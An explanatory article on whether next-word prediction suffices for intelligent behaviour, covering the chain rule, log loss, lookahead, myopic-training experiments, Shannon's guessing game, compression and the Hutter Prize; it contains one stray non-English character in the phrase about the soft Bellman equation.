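# Is next-word prediction a sufficient training objective for intelligent behaviour?

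## What is a model trained on next-word prediction asked to learn?

Next-word prediction is the task of estimating, from the opening of a text, which word comes next. Developers first train large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on this task. The idea goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon, who in 1948 suggested generating text by drawing each word according to its probability. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each word that might follow the preceding words. In the book's running example, a toy model with a four-word vocabulary takes the opening "So long and thanks for" and assigns probabilities of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

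A model trained to predict the next word learns grammar, facts and much else if it is given enough text, but people disagree about how much it can learn this way. Some critics think a model that predicts words can only improvise and cannot plan. Defenders reply that, by elementary probability, a system that always gave the right probability for the next word would also give the right probability for every complete text, so the task leaves nothing out. That reply is mathematically correct, but how much it proves about intelligent behaviour depends on what "sufficient" means.

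### Tokens and texts

Language models predict tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Software first splits text into these tokens, usually by merging symbols that often appear side by side. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives a small example. In the string abcababc, the most common pair of neighbours is ab, so the method replaces it with a new symbol, d, and the string becomes dcddc. The most common pair is now dc, and replacing it with e gives ede. On a large body of English text, the same procedure starts with about a hundred characters and ends with a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens, in which most common words have their own token. The difference rarely matters for the argument, so "next-word prediction" and "next-token prediction" mean the same thing below.

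A probability distribution over texts gives every possible text a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. A text's number is its whole-text probability, p(text). English has too many possible texts to list, so this example uses a language with only three: "the cat sat" with probability 0.4, "the cat ran" with 0.1, and "the dog ran" with 0.5.

### The chain rule

The next-word probabilities can be calculated from that list by adding and dividing. Every text begins with "the", so the first word has probability 1. Two texts continue with "cat", with a total probability of 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, and "dog" has the other 0.5. After "the cat", "sat" has probability 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 and "ran" has 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. Only "ran" can follow "the dog", so it has probability 1.

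Multiplying these numbers together for each sentence gives back the original list. The product is 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for "the cat sat", 1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for "the cat ran", and 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for "the dog ran".

This works for any distribution. Write p(w₁…wₖ) for the total probability of all texts that begin with the words w₁ to wₖ. The probability of the word wₖ, given the words before it, is by definition p(w₁…wₖ) divided by p(w₁…wₖ₋₁). For a text of n words, the product of these fractions is

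p(w₁)/1 × p(w₁w₂)/p(w₁) × p(w₁w₂w₃)/p(w₁w₂) × … × p(w₁…wₙ)/p(w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving only the last numerator, p(text). This identity is the chain rule of probability. Its proof uses no facts about language, so the identity holds for any text, including nonsense. An opening that never occurs, such as "sat the", gives 0/0, and any prediction can be used there. Splitting a text from left to right is only one possible factorisation, or way of writing the probability of the whole text as a product of probabilities for its parts.

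Real texts differ in length, so the vocabulary needs an end marker, which the model predicts like any other token. In the three-text language, the marker follows the third word with probability 1 and changes nothing. In general, though, some next-word predictors correspond to no distribution over finite texts. Suppose a predictor, after "ran", gives "ran" again probability 1 and the end marker probability 0. Each of its next-word distributions adds up to 1, yet a text containing "ran" never ends, and "the dog ran" as a finished text has probability 0. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) analyses predictors like this, which give some probability to endless sequences. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) therefore distinguishes "sequence models", which are any set of next-symbol distributions, from language models proper. This doesn't affect the defence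 of next-word prediction, which needs only the converse, that every distribution over finite texts can be expressed as a next-word predictor, and the chain rule guarantees that.

### Why the word losses add up to the text loss

The standard training score is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. The loss is 0 bits if the model gave the true word a probability of 1, 1 bit if it gave it 1/2, and 2 bits if it gave it 1/4.

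Logarithms turn products into sums, so the chain rule has a counterpart for losses. With the correct probabilities, the three texts cost the following, in bits:

| Text | p(text) | First word | Second word | Third word | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat sat | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.32 | 1.32 |
| the cat ran | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 2.32 | 3.32 |
| the dog ran | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the sum of the three word losses, which equals −log₂ p(text). For "the cat sat", 0 + 1 + 0.32 = 1.32, and −log₂ 0.4 is also 1.32.

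Weighting each text by how often it occurs gives an average of 1.36 bits. This is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of its uncertainty, and even a perfect predictor cannot average less. Suppose a model has everything right except that it gives "sat" and "ran" a probability of 0.5 each after "the cat". It then gives each of the two cat texts a probability of 0.25, and its average loss is 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 bits. The extra 0.14 bits is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution and the model's. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

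Cao and Vempala (2025) prove in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that, for texts of n tokens, n times the average next-token loss equals the KL divergence between the true and model distributions over whole texts, plus the entropy of the true distribution. Training cannot change that entropy, so minimizing the average next-token loss is the same as minimizing the whole-text divergence. This also holds for texts of different lengths, as long as every token has equal weight. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) writes the objective in that form, as a sum over whole texts that expands into a sum over all their tokens. Averaging the loss within each text first would give extra weight to the tokens in short texts.

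Baptista and colleagues also show that the divergence is a sum of next-word divergences, one for each position, each averaged over the openings that can precede that position. In the example, the model predicts wrongly only after "the cat". The divergence there is 0.28 bits and half of all texts start with that opening, so the total is 0.14 bits. Since no term can be negative, a small total means the average error is small at every position. But a bad prediction after an opening that occurs once in a million texts adds only a millionth of its divergence to the total, so a model can come very close to the minimum and still be badly wrong in rare situations.

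### Training and writing

During training, the network outputs its probabilities for the next token, the training program computes the log loss on the token that came next in the text, and an optimisation method called gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters to reduce that loss. No human has to label anything, because the next token in the text is the correct answer. Meta trained its Llama 3 models this way on about 15 trillion tokens.

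In training, the model predicts each word from the true preceding text, whatever it predicted earlier. This is called teacher forcing. Suppose a model gives "sat" a probability of 0.99 after "the cat" and "ran" 0.01, and the text turns out to be "the cat ran". The loss for "ran" is 6.6 bits, and the model then predicts the next word from "the cat ran". Adding the losses across a text depends on teacher forcing, because the chain rule multiplies the probabilities of each word given the true words before it.

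When a model writes, there is no true text to supply, so the software samples a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again to predict the next one. This is called autoregressive generation. With the correct probabilities for the three-text language, it always starts with "the", picks "cat" or "dog" with equal probability, and after "cat" picks "sat" with probability 0.8. Over many runs the three texts appear in the proportions 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, state more generally that sampling token by token from an exact predictor is equivalent to sampling complete responses from the original distribution. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) points out that an inexact predictor also defines a distribution over whole texts, and one can ask how far that distribution is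 from the true one.

Existing models are not perfect predictors, and this shows in the text they generate. Jurafsky and Martin report that sampling directly from a model's probabilities works poorly, because the many improbable tokens have enough combined probability to produce odd sentences fairly often. Developers therefore commonly raise the probabilities of likely tokens and lower those of unlikely ones before sampling. A perfect predictor would not need this adjustment, because its samples would be odd exactly as often as real texts are.

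A model trained only on next-word prediction is called a base model, and it continues the text it is given. To turn it into an assistant, developers add post-training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into instruction tuning, on examples of requests with good responses, and preference alignment, which rewards the kind of response that people preferred. Instruction tuning keeps the log loss but uses different texts. Preference alignment changes the objective. In Baptista and colleagues' formulation, the model generates its own texts and training raises their reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model. The post *next token prediction is a misleading term* objects to describing finished systems as next-token predictors, partly because the phrase refers to the first step of training. The sufficiency argument concerns the objective of that first step, and how much the later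 steps contribute to current systems is a separate question.

### The argument that nothing is left out

Much of what people count as intelligent behaviour can be expressed as text, such as an answer to a question, a proof, a plan or a working program. A probability distribution over texts covers every such request and every possible response, so one can get an answer by conditioning on the question. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and a good model should assign a high probability to "Charles" as the next word, and then to "Darwin" after "Charles". One can similarly classify a sentence as friendly or hostile by comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word.

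By the chain rule, some next-word predictor matches any such distribution exactly. That includes distributions over texts whose authors chose the ending before writing the first line, because the probabilities of the early words already reflect the planned ending. Average log loss reaches its minimum only at an exact match, so a model that misses a regularity in the texts, whether a rule of grammar or the motive of a character in a novel, has an average loss above that minimum.

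The last step is to trace the regularities in text to what produced it. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, said in a 2023 interview quoted in The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* that "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". The web page *Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a physics student interviewing an old professor. The professor thinks silently before answering, and the transcript records only the answer. To predict the transcript, a program has to arrive at the result of that thinking.

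On this argument, the objective rewards everything that intelligence contributes to text, and any remaining shortfall is a matter of scale. Even Bachmann and Nagarajan, who criticise next-token training, grant that the core of the argument, which they call "the chain-rule-of-probability defense", applies to any imaginable distribution, provided the predictor is expressive enough.

### Four things "sufficient" can mean

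One of the four claims, about representation, is that for every distribution over texts there is a next-word predictor that reproduces it. The chain rule proves this claim but does not settle the other three.

Exact next-word prediction may also take too much computation. In the three-text language, a prediction takes one addition and one division. With ten thousand tokens and texts a hundred tokens long, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible texts, and computing a next-word probability from its definition means summing over all those that share the opening. A usable model needs a faster way to get the same number, and there may not be one. Cao and Vempala therefore call next-token and whole-text modelling statistically equivalent, an equivalence that fails when computing time is taken into account, for example when a prompt asks for the prime factors of a very large number.

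Even if a good predictor exists and would run fast enough, gradient descent on a finite collection of texts may not find it. This is Bachmann and Nagarajan's main objection to the chain-rule defence. The chain rule establishes what a next-token predictor can express, but they describe tasks on which teacher forcing fails to produce an accurate one.

Finally, "sufficient" may mean that the distribution is worth matching. Suppose that the dog never ran in the world the three texts describe. A perfect predictor still writes "the dog ran" half the time, with a KL divergence of zero. Jurafsky and Martin give a milder example from real English: a model trained on many sentences beginning "The professor said that he" may learn to associate professors only with men. Developers also partly choose the distribution that a model learns to match. Baptista and colleagues suggest thinking of the true distribution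 as all the text now available on Earth, but they add that developers remove harmful material and duplicates from their web data and adjust the mix of prose, code and mathematics to improve scores on particular tests.

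## How much about whole texts must a next-word predictor know?

As in the three-text language, the correct probability of a next word comes from adding up the probabilities of complete texts, with every possible ending. So although a predictor outputs one word at a time, the correct probabilities depend on everything that might come later.

The English articles "a" and "an" show this on a small scale, because the choice between them depends on the word that follows. If a text begins "In the cage sat" and can continue only with "an owl" (probability 0.3), "an eagle" (0.1), "a parrot" (0.4) or "a hawk" (0.2), the correct probability of "an" is the total for the owl and the eagle, 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. A predictor that misjudges how likely an owl is relative to a parrot will usually give the article the wrong probability too, even though the text hasn't yet named a bird. In real English, the sum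 also includes phrases such as "an old parrot" and "an unusually large hawk".

Lookahead is using what is likely to come later in a text to predict what comes next, and it can reach much further than one word. Suppose that, given the first nine pages of a detective story, the probability that the gardener will turn out to be guilty is 0.3, and that the next word is "muddy" with probability 0.5 if he is guilty and 0.1 if he is not. The correct probability of "muddy" is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22, which depends on how likely he is to be revealed as guilty two hundred pages later.

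The sum determines which number is correct, but a predictor can get that number in different ways. A table that stores 0.4 next to "In the cage sat" is as accurate as a program that goes through the birds one by one.

### From scores for whole texts to scores for words

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, express this dependence on the future as an exact correspondence between two kinds of model. An energy-based model assigns one score, R, to a complete response to a prompt. The probability of the response is e^R divided by the sum of e^R over all possible responses. A next-word model assigns a score q(s, y) to each token y that might follow a context s, which is the prompt plus the response so far. The probability of y is e^q divided by the sum of e^q over the vocabulary. Because an energy-based model scores complete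 responses, it takes the whole text into account, but its denominator has a term for every possible response, which makes it very hard to train and to sample from.

To convert an energy-based model into a next-word model, first split R into a sum of token scores r(s, y). This is always possible, because one can set r to zero for every ordinary token and put the whole score on the end marker. Then define V(s) as the logarithm of the sum of e^q(s, y) over all possible next tokens y, and work backwards from the end of the text:

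q(s, end marker) = r(s, end marker)

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s followed by y), for every other token y

In the cage example, let e^R be 3 for "an owl", 1 for "an eagle", 4 for "a parrot" and 2 for "a hawk". These add up to 10, so the probabilities are the same as before. Only the end marker can follow "an owl", and its score is ln 3, so V("an owl") = ln 3. Likewise, V("an eagle") = ln 1. One step back, V("an") = ln(3 + 1) = ln 4 and V("a") = ln(4 + 2) = ln 6. Neither article has a score of its own, so q is ln 4 for "an" and ln 6 for "a", and the probability of "an" is 4/10. After "an", "owl" has probability 3/4, so the probability of "an owl" is 4/10 × 3/4 = 0.3, as before. Without V at the article, "a" and "an" would each have probability 0.5, and "an owl" would have probability 0.375.

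The cancellation works for any scores. Each next-word probability is e^(q − V), and the V that the recursion adds at one word is the V that the next word's probability subtracts. When the probabilities are multiplied, only the first V remains, and it equals the logarithm of the energy-based model's denominator. Subtracting V(s followed by y) from q(s, y) recovers the token score r(s, y). Blondel and colleagues' conversion is therefore a bijection, a one-to-one mapping between sets of token scores r and sets of next-word scores q.

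Their recursion is a soft版 Bellman equation, which is known from reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose actions that bring a high total reward. A Bellman equation sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leads to. Here the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and r is the immediate reward. In the ordinary version, the value of a situation is the value of the best action available there, so V("an") would be ln 3, for the owl, and the eagle would not count. The soft version replaces the maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, so every continuation counts in proportion to its weight. It suits someone who wants both high reward and varied choices, and the ideal outcome of post-training by reward has the same mathematical form. Solving a soft Bellman equation usually takes repeated approximation,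 since an agent can return to an earlier situation, but a text only gets longer, so one backward pass is enough.

### What the mapping leaves to the network

The bijection holds for unrestricted functions, meaning that q acts like a table with a separately adjustable entry for every pair of context and next token. Blondel and colleagues prove that if such a table is trained by teacher forcing, its minimum log loss equals that of an energy-based model trained on whole responses. Training doesn't require computing V, because the best table already contains it. This avoids the explicit conversion from whole-text scores to next-word scores, which takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the length of the text.

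A network of fixed size cannot set each entry separately. As Blondel and colleagues acknowledge, its q has to combine the immediate score with V, a summary of all possible futures, and compute both from the earlier text alone. A network that computes R can read the finished response in both directions. So the equality of the two minima doesn't show that the two networks would need to be the same size, or that training would find both equally easily.

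For a network that only approximates the right scores, they prove that the KL divergence between the two distributions over responses is at most 2T times the largest error in q, where T is the maximum length. The divergence is measured in nats, the unit of log loss with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If responses have at most 100 tokens and no score is off by more than 0.001, the divergence is at most 0.2 nats. The largest error is taken over every context that could follow the prompt, so one bad score is enough to make the bound useless, even if its context almost never occurs. For any chosen error level, there is a Transformer (the network design behind current language models) whose largest error is below it, but the theorem that guarantees this requires the Transformer's internal vectors to grow with the vocabulary.

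Blondel and colleagues kept the experiments that accompany the proofs small so that they could compute every sum exactly. One setting had a vocabulary of 8 and texts of 4 tokens, which makes 4,096 possible texts. The other had a vocabulary of 4 and texts of 8 tokens, which makes 65,536. They trained an energy-based Transformer that took whole texts as input and a next-word Transformer that took only the preceding tokens, in sizes of about 3,600 and 77,000 parameters. Both kinds reached the same loss, and their loss curves stayed close throughout training. When nearly all the probability belonged to a single text, the KL divergence between the models' probabilities went to zero even though their scores remained far apart.

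These results confirm the algebra and show that gradient descent can find the minimum in small cases, but they are weak evidence about language. The training program used every possible text, weighted by its exact probability, so neither network had to generalise from a sample. The target distributions also had none of the structure of real writing.

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, claims in its lay summary that a perfect next-word predictor is "acting as if it had planned out its entire response in advance". The words "as if" matter because the similarity is in the outputs, where the predictor's probabilities match those of a system that weighs complete responses. Experiments on trained networks are needed to find out whether they do anything like planning internally.

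### What a nearly correct predictor guarantees

No trained model is exact, so it matters how quickly small errors in next-word probabilities add up over longer passages. Let δ be a model's excess loss per token in nats, its average log loss minus the lowest average any predictor could reach. For texts of n tokens, the KL divergence over whole texts is nδ.

Cao and Vempala measure the remaining difference with distinguishers, which are tests for telling a model's text from real text. A k-token distinguisher takes an opening and the k tokens after it, and outputs 0 or 1. It might output 1 if those k tokens contain a grammatical error. To measure its advantage, the model is given the opening of a real text and writes the next k tokens. The advantage is the difference between how often the test outputs 1 on the model's tokens and on the real ones, averaged over texts and cutoff positions. If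 it outputs 1 on 7% of the model's passages and 2% of the real ones, its advantage is 0.05.

They prove that no k-token distinguisher, however elaborate, has an advantage above √(kδ/2). For a given opening, a distinguisher is defined by the set of passages on which it outputs 1. Its advantage there is therefore at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the true distribution give to any one set of passages. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. By the chain rule, the KL divergence over k-token passages is the sum of the expected next-token divergences at the k positions, which averages at most kδ over openings. Because the square root is concave, the average advantage over openings is at most √(kδ/2).

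For δ = 0.001 the bound comes to:

| Length of passage, k | Largest possible advantage |
|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 0.1 |
| 200 tokens | 0.32 |
| 2,000 tokens | 1 |

An advantage can never exceed 1, so at 2,000 tokens, a few pages of prose, the bound gives no information. For the bound to return to 0.1 at that length, δ would have to fall to 0.00001. The bound is a worst case, and a real model may do much better. The bound is also hard to apply, because the loss that developers measure includes the entropy of the text, which nobody knows exactly, so δ is unknown as well.

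### Why the lowest loss defeats small tests

Cao and Vempala prove their main theorem without assuming that δ is small. They use boosting, which improves a predictor by correcting the errors that a test detects. Here the test is a k-token distinguisher with advantage α over the model. For each passage that the test flags by outputting 1, the correction multiplies the model's probability by e^(−α), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Passages that start at neighbouring positions overlap and can't all be corrected at once, so Cao and Vempala divide the passages into k groups with no overlaps inside a group, and correct the group in which the test does best. They prove that this lowers the model's loss by at least α²/(4k) per token. With α = 0.1 and k = 20, the probability of each flagged passage falls by about a tenth before rescaling, and the loss falls by at least 0.000125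 nats per token.

A corrected model is a somewhat larger network that contains the original model and the test. If somewhat larger networks have almost the same loss as the best network of the current size, no small test can have much of an advantage over that best network, because using the test to correct it would produce a somewhat larger network with noticeably lower loss. The developer can conclude this without looking for a test.

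A modest increase in model size can also reduce the loss by a given amount only a limited number of times. A model that gives every token the same probability has an excess loss of at most the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For an advantage of 0.1, passages of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 10,000, the loss can therefore fall by 0.000125 nats at most about 74,000 times. If we pick a starting size at random from a list of 740,000 sizes, there is at least a 90% chance that the next size up brings no reduction that large.

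The theorem applies to any passage length k and tolerance ε. Training networks of two neighbouring sizes to their lowest loss gives, with probability at least 0.9, a model whose k-token passages no distinguisher of bounded size and running time can tell from real ones with an advantage above ε. If the distinguishers have at most ℓ nodes, the size of the model is at most proportional to k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴. This bound is polynomial in k and does not depend on the length of the texts. Cao and Vempala give the example of training texts that contain correct mathematical derivations. If a small network can check a derivation of up to k tokens, a model with the lowest loss must produce derivations that pass the check almost as often as the real ones.

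This theorem gives a stronger reason than the chain rule alone to expect coherence from next-word training, because it applies to imperfect networks of limited size. The argument still has large gaps. The theorem concerns recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a set of internal values forward, whereas most current language models are Transformers. It also assumes that training finds the network with the lowest loss on the true distribution among all networks of the permitted size. Gradient descent does not guarantee this, and Cao and Vempala leave open how many texts training would need.

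Running time is a further problem. To correct one next-word probability, the network in their proof goes through every possible k-token continuation. A second correction has to run the corrected network on every continuation, so the running times multiply. For a vocabulary of two symbols, the bound on running time contains the factor k2^k raised to a power proportional to k/ε². With k = 20, ε = 0.1 and the unspecified constant set to 1, that factor has more than 14,000 digits. The proof keeps the network small by reusing the same memory for each continuation, but this doesn't save time. Cao and Vempala think exponential time is unavoidable for some texts, such as large numbers followed by their prime factors.

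They also present the theorem as an answer to the worry that errors accumulate as a model writes. It answers that worry only partly, because every passage in the definition of advantage starts from a human-written opening. The guarantee covers the next k tokens after that opening, but not what a model writes after many pages of its own text.

### Preparing for later words

Besides looking ahead to get the current word right, a network may do work at one word that is useful only for a later one. The post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues informally that training encourages this. A Transformer computes internal values at each position in the text, and at later positions it can read those values through a mechanism called attention. When training lowers the loss at a later word, the gradient passes back through attention and adjusts the calculations at earlier words too, so they can come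 to include results that are irrelevant to the next word. If the network's capacity is limited, it may give up a little accuracy on an easy word to prepare for a hard one.

The post distinguishes such preparation from steering a text towards words that are easy to continue. Teacher forcing doesn't reward steering, because the text continues with the real next word regardless of what the model predicted. A comment under the post gives the example of a model that has to predict the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and then the eleventh. One part of the model processes the question, and two other parts each produce one answer. Training shapes the shared part to help with both answers. But it doesn't teach the part that produces the first answer to hide a hint for the second in the decimals, as in 55.0000000000034. The decimals would make the first answer worse, and the hint wouldn't reach the second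 part, which receives the true first answer in training.

How much a model prepares for later words is an empirical question. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) compare two explanations for why a model's internal values at one word help to predict later words. One is "pre-caching", in which the network computes something now because it will be useful later. The other is "breadcrumbs", in which whatever helps with the next word happens to help with later words too. To separate the two, they trained "myopic" networks by blocking the gradients that run from later losses to earlier positions.

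They first built an artificial task that strongly favours preparation. The network read a stream of random numbers and usually had to repeat the current one, but at random moments it had to output a sum of sines calculated from the previous ten. When the sum was required 30% of the time, an ordinary two-layer network reached a loss of 0.003 and a myopic one reached 1.03. Always answering zero would have given a loss of 1.26. The ordinary network had learned to calculate each sine as soon as its number appeared.

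The effect was much smaller in ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on short passages of web text. Its loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, against 5.33 for a network that could not read earlier positions. The model therefore kept most of the benefit of earlier text even when training did not reward preparing for later words. A network that read the ordinary model's earlier values, but was trained only for the current word, reached 3.26. This suggests that preparing for later words raises the ordinary model's loss by only about 0.02 per word. The difference between myopic and ordinary training grew with size in models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, although these runs started from models that had already had ordinary training. The post reports the same trend from informal experiments but gives no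 figures.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) found a larger gap on simple children's stories, where very small models reached a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. The gap may be larger than in the GPT-2 result partly because the method handicaps a myopic network more. Wu and colleagues let later losses adjust the weights that turn earlier values into a form attention can use, while Rofin and colleagues blocked that too. Even so, their myopic models represented parts of speech and other simple syntax about as well as the ordinary ones.

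Rofin and colleagues also studied the version of Google's Gemma 2 with about 2 billion parameters. For each of thousands of internal features, they measured whether switching it off mainly affected the prediction of the next word or of later words. They then trained a simple linear predictor to guess words up to five tokens further ahead from the model's internal values. The features that mattered most for later predictions were less useful for this guessing, which they take as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. But a linear predictor with a range of five tokens would miss preparation that is more complex or that helps only further ahead. Such preparation seems most likely to be needed in code and other formal text, and many of the features with the strongest effect on later words had to do with that kind of text.

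## Would a perfect model of text have to be intelligent?

Experiments on lookahead test imperfect networks, but the argument that prediction is a sufficient objective is about a perfect predictor. Defenders of the argument expect such a predictor to do whatever the people who write texts can do. The idea goes back to an experiment on how well people predict English.

### Shannon's guessing game

Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, with the space counting as a 27th letter. The person guessed until each letter was right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. In a passage that begins "There is no reverse on a motorcycle", 79 of the 102 characters took one guess, 8 took two, and only 8 took more than five. The first R of "reverse" took 15 guesses and the V took 17, but the three letters after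 the V took one each. Wrong guesses are most common at the start of words and syllables, where the text could continue in many ways.

He then ran a larger test, on a biography of Thomas Jefferson, to see how much the preceding text helps. With no preceding letters, the best first guess is the space, which is right 18% of the time. With 100 preceding letters, the person's first guess was right 80% of the time. Shannon estimated from the guess counts that English has an entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter for a reader who knows the previous 100 letters. The entropy would be 4.75 bits if all 27 symbols were equally likely, and accounting for single-letter frequencies lowers it only to 4.03.

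The upper estimate treats the guess counts as a code for the text. Anyone who would make exactly the same guesses could recover the passage from the counts (1, 1, 1, 5, 1 and so on), so the counts carry the same information as the passage. Most of them are 1, so they take few bits to record. Shannon proved the formula for the lower estimate only for an ideal guesser, and relied on rough calculations to apply it to a person.

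The game also works from right to left, and the entropy is the same in both directions. Guessing the letter before the known ones felt much harder, but on samples of 101 letters the first guess was right 66 times, compared with 70 times in the usual direction.

Guess counts don't show how confident the person was, since someone who is 99% sure of a letter and someone who is 40% sure may both guess it first. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, therefore had people bet on the next letter at odds of 27 for 1. Someone who always puts half their money on the right letter multiplies it by 13.5 at each step, which corresponds to a log loss of log₂(27/13.5) = 1 bit per letter. This method gave an entropy of at most 1.3 bits per letter. Matt Mahoney, a specialist in data compression, thinks this is too high because people overestimate the chance of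 rare events. He puts the value at 1.1 bits or less in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*.

All these estimates are based on human predictions. A predictor better than any human might reach a lower loss, so the estimates don't measure how predictable English is to an ideal predictor.

### From predictions to compressed files

Shannon imagined that the guesser had an "identical twin" who would make all the same guesses and could therefore recover the passage from the guess counts. No real person has such a twin, but two copies of a computer program can make identical predictions, so any next-word predictor can be used to compress files.

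The standard technique is arithmetic coding. It gives each text a section of the line from 0 to 1 whose width equals the text's probability. In the three-text language, "the" keeps the whole line, "cat" gets the lower half and "dog" the upper half. After "cat", "sat" gets the lower 80% of the remaining section, from 0 to 0.4. The sender transmits enough binary digits to identify a stretch of the line that lies entirely inside the text's section:

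| Text | Section | Code | Bits sent | −log₂ p(text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat sat | 0 to 0.4 | 00 | 2 | 1.32 |
| the cat ran | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0111 | 4 | 3.32 |
| the dog ran | 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The code 1 identifies the upper half of the line, so a single digit is enough for "the dog ran". The code 00 identifies the stretch from 0 to 0.25, and 0111 the stretch from 0.4375 to 0.5. The receiver runs the same predictor, finds the section the code falls in, and reads off the words.

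Rounding up to whole digits adds fewer than two bits to the compressed file for a text of any length. For a book, the file's size is therefore practically the same as the predictor's total log loss, and lowering the loss shortens the file. Conversely, a compressor that uses L bits for a text in effect gives it a probability of 2⁻ᴸ, so a better compressor is also a better model of text.

### Passing Turing's test by division

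In the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Mahoney (2009), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, argues that a machine that could calculate the probability of every dialogue would pass. Given a question q, it would calculate the probability of each possible answer a as

p(a given q) = p(q followed by a) / p(q)

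and choose its answer according to these probabilities. Suppose that one dialogue in a million begins by asking what colour the sky is, and that six in ten million begin with that question and the answer "Blue". The machine then answers "Blue" with probability 0.6, exactly as often as people do. For a follow-up question, q is the whole conversation so far.

Mahoney assumes that the judge and the human contestant would give the same answers with the same probabilities, and that the judge notices any departure from them. He argues that dropping these assumptions only helps the machine. If people differ, the judge will attribute some of the machine's odd answers to normal variation, and a less observant judge may miss some wrong answers.

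Mahoney's earlier *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999) makes the stronger claim that ideal compression is harder than passing the Turing test. In his version of the test, the machine wins if its answers surprise the judge less, on average, than the human's do. Suppose people answer "Blue" and "Grey" equally often, but the judge expects "Blue" 90% of the time. The human's answers surprise the judge by 1.74 bits on average. A machine that always says "Blue" surprises the judge by only 0.15 bits, so it wins even though it models people's answers very poorly.

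As in the cage example, a table of stored probabilities would predict just as well, although a table of every possible dialogue would be far too large to build. Perfect prediction therefore implies anything like thought only if the predictor is also small enough to build, so that it has to exploit regularities in the texts instead of listing them.

### Short programs and the Hutter Prize

*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) describes Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, in which short explanations count for more. If a computer runs random bits as its program, M(x) is the probability that its output begins with the text x. Each extra bit in a program halves its chance of coming up, so M(x) is high if a short program produces x. The predicted probability that x continues with y is M(xy)/M(x), the same division as in Mahoney's argument.

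The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, a Q&A page about a compression competition, illustrates the idea with the first 1,000 decimal digits of π. They look random to someone who doesn't recognise them, and that person could only guess the next digit. But a short program can calculate all 1,000 digits and then the next one. Solomonoff's predictor would give that program far more weight than one that stored the digits as a list.

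For every probability distribution μ that a computer program can calculate, there is a constant c > 0 such that M(x) ≥ c × μ(x) for every text x. Taking logarithms shows that the predictor's total log loss on any text is at most log₂(1/c) bits more than that of a predictor that used μ from the start. The constant c is roughly 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. If L is a million, the total excess is at most about a million bits, whether the text has a million words or a trillion. So if a program can calculate the distribution of human text, Solomonoff's predictor approaches that distribution without any built-in knowledge of language.

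No computer can run this predictor exactly. Calculating M(x) means adding up the chances of every program that eventually produces x, and no algorithm can always tell whether a program that is still running will ever produce it. A computer can only raise its estimate as it finds more such programs. Marcus Hutter extended the theory from predicting to acting with an idealised agent called AIXI, but he had to add a reward for the agent to pursue.

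Marcus Hutter also funds the Hutter Prize, which offers money for compressing one gigabyte of Wikipedia into less space than the current record (*500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*). The score includes the size of the decompression program, so a contestant can't win by moving the text into the program or by using a giant lookup table.

The contest's question-and-answer page uses a passage about web documents, with twelve words missing, to show why good compression might require understanding. Someone who knows no English can guess a few of the words by repeating nearby ones. Another missing word is "two", in a phrase about how many types of reference there are, and a reader can work it out by counting the types in the list that follows. Other gaps require specialist knowledge of markup languages. Each additional kind of knowledge lowers the loss a little.

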